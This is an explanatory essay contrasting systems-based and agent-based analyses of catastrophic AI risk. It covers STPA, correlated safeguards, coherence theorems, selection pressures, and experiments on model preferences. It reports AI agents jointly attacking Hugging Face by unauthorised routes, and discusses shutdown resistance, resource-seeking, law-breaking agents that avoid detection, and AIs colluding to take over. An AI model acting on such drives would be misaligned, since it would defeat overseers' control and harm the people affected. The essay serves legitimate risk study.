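# Complex-systems and agent-centred analyses of AI risk

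## Two ways of analysing how AI could cause a catastrophe

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what to study. Some start from an individual AI and ask what goals it has, what it can do, and what would happen to people if it achieved its goals. Others start from the firms, states, markets and many AIs around it, and look for harm that their interactions could cause without anyone intending it. This choice affects which accidents researchers look for and which remedies they think are worth funding.

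An incident from July 2026 can be analysed in both ways. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 AI agents being tested at OpenAI jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. The *agent model* starts with the goals and abilities of an individual AI, so an investigator using it asks what these agents were trying to achieve and which training produced that aim. The *systems model* starts with the interactions among AIs, people and institutions, so an investigator using it asks which controls were weak or missing, what incentives the company's staff had, and which links between the agents let them act together.

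METR, the research nonprofit that published these findings in August, had called a month earlier for inquiries into the agents' aims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" lay behind such misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and might also run ablation tests, removing part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR also wants them to ask which safeguards were active at the time, but its main aim is to find the root cause and a way to fix it.

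Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside doubt that accidents in complex systems have a root cause in any useful sense. In their 2022 essay series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, they argued that an investigator learns more by listing the many conditions that contributed to an accident than by looking for the one that started it.

Commentators on that summer's incidents split along similar lines. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex-systems research, warned that talk of AIs "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more troubled that agents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised, and that this happened at several companies with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its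 AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that critics scolded the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for calling the groups of agents "civilizations", which they thought drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility.

A *complex system* consists of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by studying each part separately. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI does what the people it acts for want. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The distinction between the two models is much like the one Grey and Segerie (2025) draw in *The AI Risk Spectrum* between misalignment risks, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human intentions, and systemic risks, which no single actor intends. They expect most real cases to combine several causes, so a researcher who starts with one model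 may well need the other later.

### Origins of the disagreement

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI would get far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might very quickly become overwhelmingly capable, before any rival could catch up, and that its goals would then determine humanity's future. Hanson argued from economic history that innovation mostly arrives in small pieces, which firms copy, sell and recombine, so he expected many projects to advance more or less together.

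Much of the later dispute about method follows from this disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the firms and markets around the leading AI soon stop mattering, and researchers should concentrate on that AI's goals. If Hanson is right, the future is *multipolar*, meaning that many powerful AIs or actors compete and none dominates. Any one AI's goals then explain little of the outcome compared with the rules and pressures of the competition.

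Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, questioned a different assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that very advanced AI must be a goal-seeking agent. He proposed that it could instead take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, a limited budget and a point at which it stops. One might translate, another design circuits, another develop new services. Together they could match anything a single superintelligent agent might do, yet none would need long-range goals of its own. Drexler did not consider such a world safe, because people could misuse the services or combine them badly. Those who expect goal-seeking AI often reason about an agent's *utility function*, which gives each outcome a numerical score that the agent tries to maximise. The agents of July 2026 fit neither picture neatly, because they were many separate systems with assigned tasks but acted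 jointly.

### How a systems analysis works

The systems model takes its methods from engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. Earlier safety engineers explained an accident as a chain of events and tried to find the event that started it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object that a chain captures only one-way causation and omits feedback loops, multiple causes and self-reinforcing pressures.

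Suppose an operator at a chemical plant ignores an alarm and a tank bursts. An investigator looking for a root cause may stop at human error. But the alarm had sounded falsely forty times that week, the company had cut maintenance, and managers paid bonuses for uninterrupted production. Each of these is a *contributing factor*, a condition that makes an accident more likely without causing it alone. If the company only dismisses the operator, the next one will work under the same conditions. This has some bearing on regulation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not explained how companies should do one.

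Safety engineers make the same point by calling safety an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the phrase a fairly exact meaning, which is that safety can be described simply at the level of the whole system, but only in a needlessly complicated way at the level of its components. A valve can be reliable because it does what its specification requires, but whether it is safe depends on what surrounds it.

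Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this approach to AI. The contributing factors they list include the cost of adding safety features, the staff and computing power given to safety teams, the judgement of leaders, competitive pressure, and regulation. They give special weight to safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who build a system. In this they follow Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who considers it the most important factor to fix to reduce accidents in an industry. A researcher can therefore reduce risk without fixing any specific failure, for example by making a safety test so cheap that every developer runs it. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged the danger that work linked only indirectly to its purpose can drift away from it.

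To organise the factors, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical firm can use a less poisonous substance (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika associate alignment work mainly with reducing hazard, monitoring with reducing exposure, and robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual conditions, with reducing vulnerability. Work on institutions can lower all three. The factors are multiplied only to show that they interact, not to calculate a measured probability. An extended version divides the product by people's ability to cope with the damage. In an existential catastrophe that ability is zero, and the risk grows without limit. They therefore reject the idea that, beyond some level of reliability,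 further improvement is hardly worthwhile.

Leveson turned the systems approach into a step-by-step procedure called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is a form of *hazard analysis*, in which engineers study how a system can reach a dangerous state and which controls should prevent it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give practical directions in *STPA Handbook*, and Mylius (2025) adapts the procedure to AI companies in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. An invented company that lets an AI agent maintain its software can illustrate the four steps.

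1. *Losses and hazards.* The analysts write down the losses, outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, and the hazards, states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, supply a suitable pair. The loss is that people no longer control the company's code and infrastructure; the hazard is that safeguards do not match what the deployed model can actually do. Turned round, the hazard becomes a requirement that safeguards match or exceed the model's abilities at all times.

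2. *Control structure.* Next comes a diagram of who or what directs what, and what information flows back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI. In the invented company, a safety team sets the agent's permissions, a monitoring program reports to that team, and a product team installs new versions of the model.

3. *Unsafe control actions.* For every instruction in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways in which it could produce a hazard. The safety team might never restrict the agent's permissions. It might restrict the wrong ones and blind its own monitoring program. It might act too late, or lift the restriction too soon.

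4. *Loss scenarios.* Finally the analysts work out why each unsafe action might occur. Perhaps the safety team acts too late because it relies on tests of the previous version. The product team installed a stronger one on Friday, and no rule obliged it to tell anyone.

In this story, the tests were accurate for the model they covered, both teams followed their instructions, and the agent worked as trained. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that hazards can arise even when every AI in a system operates exactly as trained. The remedy here is a rule that the safety team must test each new version before it goes live. A researcher who examined only the agent's goals would have had little reason to propose that rule.

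Some evidence suggests that the procedure finds real faults. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The evidence for AI is thinner. Carlucci and colleagues applied a related method to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. The published arrangements name someone who may expand a model's deployment, but no one who may scale it back or pause a system. Companies may well have assigned these powers internally without saying so publicly.

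Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge two limits of such methods. Different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and identify different hazards. And no one can yet assign reliable probabilities to the scenarios, because a catastrophic loss of control has no precedent from which to estimate them. A company can therefore use STPA to decide where to look for hazards, but not to settle disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is.

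### Safeguards with a shared weakness

The systems model does change the estimated risk when a developer relies on several safeguards at once. If there are four safeguards, each fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, then all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 times. But if a shared cause, such as a false assumption behind all four designs, defeats them together 5% of the time, the probability of joint failure is slightly above 0.05, or one in 20, which is about 500 times higher.

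Testing the safeguards one at a time may not reveal the difference. If each fails about 5.3% of the time when the shared cause is absent, its overall failure rate is still 10%, as in the independent case. A fifth safeguard adds little protection if the same false assumption defeats it too. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", where a system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. The independent safeguards together provide four nines, and the linked ones about 1.3.

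In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far this problem affects alignment research. Many AI developers and researchers now favour defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect protections so that if one fails, another still works. Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged which conditions threaten which techniques. The three cheapest techniques are training a model to give answers that people rate highly, doing the same with an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including sudden jumps in capability and models that learn early to feign good behaviour. This overlap is unsurprising, because all three techniques rely on the same standard way of training models.

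Other pairings looked better. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers read and adjust a model's internal states, have largely different weaknesses. The two would cover almost every condition on the list if anyone can get them to work together.

These are Dung and Mai's considered judgements; they measured no correlations and call the analysis exploratory. Even so, it undercuts any estimate of safety that multiplies the failure rates of similar techniques. It also shows how the two models can be combined, since the techniques all act on an individual AI while the argument concerns how protections interact. Dung and Mai add that the approaches with the fewest shared weaknesses tend to reduce performance the most, and that private companies will hesitate to adopt them for fear of falling behind. Competition can therefore push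 every developer towards the same vulnerable set of safeguards.

### Objections and replies

Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that the field should spread its research funding and effort, much as an investor holds a varied portfolio, because many factors affect safety and they multiply one another. Individual researchers could still specialise.

An interpretability researcher who responded to the essay thought the analogy with investing was mistaken. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance. People trying to prevent an existential catastrophe have no reason to make that trade, because they want to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible. How to divide researchers among topics then depends on what each person is good at and on whether each additional person contributes more or less than the last. Concentrating researchers on fewer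 topics might even be better if alignment work protects anyone only once it is complete. The researcher agreed, however, that variety helps in finding out which approaches work.

The criticism succeeds against the portfolio analogy, but the argument from multiplication can hold without it. Suppose a technical method works with probability 0.8 and developers adopt it with probability 0.2, so that the chance of both is 0.16. Raising the method's probability by ten percentage points increases that chance to 0.18, while raising adoption by ten points increases it to 0.24. Adoption, the neglected factor, offers the larger gain, and this reasoning does not depend on variance. However, it supports working on the weakest factor rather than on everything, and complex-systems theory does not provide the estimate needed to identify that factor.

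Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a more basic criticism of the study of complex systems in a 2023 dialogue with Nora Ammann, a researcher interested in what alignment can learn from the field. He said that he had spent time on its literature and suspected that much of it had little content. He also doubted that people from so many disciplines had a common method for settling disputes and building on one another's results. Ammann defended the field as a source of ideas about how order and behaviour arise in very different kinds of systems, which she thought were relevant to AI.

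Habryka's complaint is persuasive against the more general statements. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. This is true, but a government can't use it to predict which of its interventions will have them. The complaint is weaker against STPA, which prescribes definite steps and produces a record that a second analyst can dispute line by line. It is also weaker against the arithmetic of shared failures. But these methods come from engineering and probability theory, and a reader could adopt both and still doubt that a general science of complex systems is of much use for understanding AI.

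### Who holds the systems view

Researchers who agree on the method still disagree about the danger. Hendrycks is among the most alarmed. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI scientists signed it. He has also argued that natural selection may favour AIs over humans. Other researchers whose analysis starts from institutions fear *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AIs replace people in them.

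Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, scholars of existential risk, take the risk of extinction seriously but criticise how their own field studies it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a narrow, technology-minded outlook had shaped the field's definitions and priorities. They wanted researchers to examine societies' vulnerabilities and responses as carefully as the hazards, and to draw on a wider range of people and methods.

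Safety engineers have separate objections to the mainstream, often about systems already in use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), written in Leveson's tradition, criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by a large panel of experts. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues, among other things, that current practice confuses safety with better functioning and shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and consumers, an argument that doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

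Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are sceptical of superintelligence scenarios, but in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in human habits and organisations than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence must result. They recommend institutional reform and greater societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

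## Does capability make an AI a single goal-seeker?

Anyone who uses the agent model assumes that a very capable AI will have goals stable enough to explain what it does. The bounded services that Drexler described would not have such goals. Supporters of the model argue, however, that these goals come with capability, whether or not designers intend them. They reason that a capable system avoids choices that defeat its own purposes, and so acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Under most utility functions, it would score higher with more resources and lower if somebody switched it off.

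Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave this argument its best-known early form. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will appear in advanced AI of any design unless designers deliberately counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and to protect its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. Researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions in which an agent would gain by changing its goals. For instance, it might add a taste for revenge and show this to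 a rival as a deterrent.

### The money pump

The link between capability and utility functions rests on a thought experiment. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1. The agent accepts each swap and ends up with A again, $3 poorer.

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes such an agent as following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would have left it strictly better off. In another of his examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If no reshuffling of the money would save more lives, then some consistent price per life, perhaps $500,000, fits the administrator's choices. Yudkowsky claims only that the administrator acts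 as if he had such a price, even if he has never thought of one or finds the idea repugnant.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem usually cited here, which says that an agent chooses as if it were maximising *expected utility* if and only if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

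- *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

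The trader above exploits a failure of transitivity. Many people also violate independence. Most prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m), which means U($1m) < 0.9 × U($5m), so no utility function satisfies both.

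Yudkowsky shows how this also leads to a loss. A coin toss decides whether a player gets nothing or plays for money, and a switch sets whether they play for a certain $1 million or the $5 million gamble. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch from the certain million to the gamble. If the player wins the toss, they pay another penny to move it back.

Omohundro thought that an AI able to improve itself would remove more of its inconsistencies than people do. People are under pressure to fix only the ones that competitors exploit, whereas the AI could search its own design for all of them, as long as the search did not require too many resources.

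### Consistent choices without goals

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that these arguments prove much less than they seem to. For any system, we can define a utility function that awards 1 point whenever the system does exactly what it would do in that situation and 0 points otherwise. The system maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches, which counts as an expected-utility maximiser and cannot be exploited, yet has no interest in resources or its own survival. The fact that an AI maximises some utility function therefore does not imply that it will resist shutdown.

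Shah agreed that no one would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about what people build and doesn't follow from the theorem. Omohundro had assumed goals from the start by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish something in the world.

Defenders can reply that training supplies the missing premise. Developers reward an agent for results, such as code that passes its tests, and a system that runs in circles gets poor results. Such training should weed out circular preferences, along with any odd utility function that would make circling look rational. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the arguments fall short of proof but still identify a pressure towards goals. Shah seems right about the logic. The conclusion can survive his objection only if the AI cares about outcomes, and evidence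 for that has to come from how companies train their systems.

### Options left unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) challenged the completeness condition in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, does mention them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

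Completeness is a substantial assumption. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It differs from exact indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. The person starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap violates a preference, but the person has lost the dollar. Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option worse than one already turned down. Someone who follows the rule refuses the second swap. He showed that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason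 backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Part of this dispute is about the term "coherence theorem", which Yudkowsky uses loosely. He concedes in a footnote to his essay that his examples are intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. But the argument also has a substantive gap, because an agent that leaves some options unranked can avoid sure losses without maximising any utility function. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce such an agent. In later work, Thornley treats it as something to aim for, because an AI with no preference between being shut down early and running for longer would have no reason to give anything up to prevent the shutdown.

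### Many drives in one system

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope raised a different doubt, based on how reinforcement learning works. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in the situations where it arrived. A toddler who tastes juice after reaching for a cup becomes more likely to reach when juice is in sight. Over time this produces many "shards", learned influences on behaviour that are active in some contexts and not others. Turner and Pope expected something similar in AIs. If they are right, a trained system, somewhat like a person, would have many drives rather than one goal, and these might include real concern for people.

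Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect training to produce many conflicting drives that nobody chose. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is the organisation most closely identified with the agent model. In their view, a mind like this will resolve its conflicts as it becomes more capable, because conflict wastes resources, and very few of the possible resolutions leave room for human beings. The disagreement is therefore over whether some concern for people would survive that process. Coherence arguments cannot settle it, because they do not restrict what an agent values.

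### MIRI's reply to a world of many AIs

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky rejected the hope that rival AIs in a multipolar world would hold one another in check, and Soares shares his view. He argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs could make reliable agreements by reasoning about one another's code, but people could not take part because they could not verify such agreements or offer comparable ones. The AIs could then divide the available resources among themselves and treat people much as a single agent would.

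This works only if none of the powerful AIs has a reason to side with people. A few reliably aligned ones would bargain on humanity's behalf. So MIRI's position on many AIs depends on its view that nobody yet knows how to align even one.

Soares made the same point against other researchers in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment. His analogy was human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. He reviewed several research plans, including political ones, and argued that most did not address this difficulty. Even governments that coordinated perfectly would still need to know how to build an AI that does what they want. This is a fair criticism of proposals to substitute better institutions for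 alignment, but it has less force against proposals to use institutions to delay dangerous systems until the technical work is done.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They were defending their own AI work against the charge that it will destroy the world, so they are not neutral. Still, researchers can now check some of the theory against real models.

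### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in language models. Their project provides some of the best evidence for the agent model, although it came from the Center for AI Safety of Hendrycks, a leading advocate of systems analysis.

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, which had to answer only "A" or "B", and repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

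P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts the gap between two averages into a probability. A close match means a single ranking explains most of a model's choices.

The match improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences, which make a money pump possible, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas choosing at random between each pair would produce them in 25%. The models also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

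Some of the findings resemble Omohundro's drives. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their stronger preferences were reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Other findings point the opposite way. Larger models generally ranked outcomes lower if those outcomes would give an AI coercive power.

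The models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not choose "no preference", so the experiment can't easily distinguish indifference from Thornley's gaps. Most of the answers also concern imagined situations, and a model may behave differently over a long task. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results of surveys of models' cultural values could change considerably with the format of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by reversing the options and averaging, but averaging can also hide it, because a model that always answers "A" would appear perfectly indifferent.

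### Are long-task failures systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined mistakes instead of preferences. If a capable AI fails because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, its errors should look alike when it repeats a task. If it fails because it loses its way, they should vary. The team separated the two using a standard decomposition:

Error = Bias² + Variance

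Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

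Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with reasoning above the median length were markedly more erratic than shorter attempts, though about equally accurate.

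Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (erratic error), so they apparently learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

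Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Critics soon replied, and a LessWrong post in February 2026 argued that the paper overstates its case. One reason for caution is that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount. If a model's error consists of 60 units of bias and 40 of variance, and its successor's consists of 5 and 15, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. Yet the successor has less of both, and is more dependable in pursuing whatever it pursues.

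The choice of tasks also matters, because each had a known right answer and the team believed that the training goals did not seriously conflict with the intended ones. They acknowledge that if developers specify a goal badly, bias could come to dominate as models improve. MIRI worries mainly that even a model trained on exactly the right goal may end up pursuing something else. The team expects this kind of bias to shrink as models become more capable, but MIRI disputes this. The team also found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent acting in the world often cannot undo its steps and try again, but learning to check and correct itself might make it more consistent in a similar way.

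The two experiments are compatible because a model can rank outcomes consistently in one-letter answers and still act inconsistently during a task of several hundred steps. Together, they suggest that models develop consistent preferences before they can act on them for long. If so, the agent model is a better guide to what capable systems may become than to how the 2025 models failed.

### Is it useful to speak of an AI's drives?

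The same disagreement arose in 2026 after the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a more hopeful scenario called *Plan A*. Séb Krier of Google objected that *Plan A* still assumed that advanced capabilities must come in the form of a single entity with its own drives. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, the group replied that people inside the leading AI companies routinely speak of models' motivations because such language is "useful and predictive". It added that its scenario contained many AIs with many different goals.

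Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who sides with Krier, thinks this last point misses the objection. Krier was asking whether any individual AI has goals coherent enough to count as one agent, and having more AIs does not settle that question. Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets that people give software. He also notes that developers increasingly combine many specialised models, which they start up for a task and then discard.

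The AI Futures Project is right that a description can be justified if it predicts behaviour, but the predictions have to cover the relevant span of time. An observer who attributed a common aim to the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have anticipated their next moves, but would not have known whether the aim would outlast the test. Arguments about takeover depend on goals that persist across tasks and copies, and a description's success at predicting behaviour over an afternoon is weak evidence of such goals.

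### What researchers should study if the agent model is right

On the agent model, the most valuable research concerns individual AIs and what they are trying to do. Theorists study what makes something an agent and when it would accept correction, as in Thornley's work on unranked options. Alignment researchers try to give a particular system the goals its developers intend. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, proposed retraining a model so that its preferences match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reported that this reduced political bias. Others investigate which goals a given kind of training produces, a question on which Turner and Pope disagree with MIRI. The experiments above make this last question look especially urgent, because no one can work out from the coherence arguments what a trained system will value.

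MIRI spent most of its history on the theory of agents, but in a January 2024 strategy update it ranked policy first, public communication second and research third. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its analysis of the risk still starts from the goals of an individual AI, but it now mainly seeks an international agreement between governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

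## Does natural selection favour AIs over humans?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between states will spread AIs that preserve themselves and seek power, whether or not anyone intends this. He focuses on which AIs people copy and which they abandon, whereas the coherence arguments try to infer what an AI would want from its capability. His argument combines the agent and systems models, because it explains the traits of individual agents by the system that selects them.

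Hendrycks calls something "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at the expense of others, so a selfish AI may have no hostile aims. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and software that takes over a person's job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word even to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

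### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together produce natural selection. None of them mentions genes.

- *Variation.* Individuals differ in their traits. AI agents can differ in their goals, their planning ability and their picture of the world.
- *Retention.* Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models and reuse designs and training data, and rivals imitate whatever succeeds.
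- *Differential fitness.* Some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt the cheaper or more accurate agent, and its maker runs more copies of it.

AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection, but so does the history of web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. Chrome did so well that Microsoft eventually built its own browser on the same technology, yet people don't fear a takeover by browsers. Meeting the conditions means that selection will occur, but Hendrycks needs a further argument about which traits it will spread.

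The argument is that competition favours AIs with fewer constraints. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and occasionally has a profitable option that the other lacks. Over many decisions the rival earns more, and other companies copy it or lose business. Selection also favours AIs that are hard to shut down, because managers will readily switch off an AI that nobody depends on, but not one that runs half the company's daily operations. A careful developer can't solve the problem by building a safe AI, because others will build less constrained ones that outcompete it.

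Animals help one another, usually because they are related or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that either reason will protect people, since AIs that outperform us at everything would gain little from our help. He also expects AIs to evolve quickly, because the pace of evolution depends on the number of generations, and software can go through a great many while one child grows up.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they can't read a modern neural network that way. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but their willingness to accept systems they understand less well doesn't show that they would accept systems that work against their owners.

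### The Price equation

The Price equation describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies it to lineages of AI agents. In words, the change in the average is an effect of selection plus an effect of transmission. Selection changes the average when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, or fewer. Transmission changes it when copies differ from their originals. In symbols:

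Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the difference between the individual's trait value and the average trait value of its copies. A bar or an E marks an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

In a hypothetical population of AI agents, half are strict and half are lax. Each round, a strict agent leaves 1.0 copies and a lax one leaves 1.1. Let z be 1 for lax agents and 0 for strict ones, so that z̄ is the lax share. The average number of copies is 1.05 and its covariance with z is 0.025, so the selection term is 0.025 / 1.05, or about 0.024. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero. The lax share therefore rises from 50% to about 52% in one round. After 25 rounds it is about 92%, or nearly eleven lax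 agents for every strict one.

Suppose developers find some of the new lax copies in each round and turn them back into strict ones. The transmission term then becomes negative. If they correct 5% of lax copies, it is about −0.026 in the first round, which slightly outweighs the selection term, so the lax share begins to fall. It settles at 45%, where the two terms cancel. In general, if developers correct a fraction u of lax copies, the lax share settles at 1 − 11u, so lax agents disappear when u is above about 9%. This threshold rises with the lax agents' advantage. If they left 1.5 copies each, developers would have to correct a third of the copies.

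The outcome depends on whether correction outpaces the competitive advantage. Lewontin's conditions hold in every version of the example, even the one in which lax agents die out, so we cannot judge from those conditions alone whether to worry.

Cadotte warns that testing agents one at a time can miss the effects of selection, which can push a population past a safety limit even when no agent changes. Suppose a regulator had approved the uncorrected population above on condition that lax agents stayed below 60%. The population would break that limit in the fifth round, but retesting any single agent would reveal nothing new.

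### Selection by breeders

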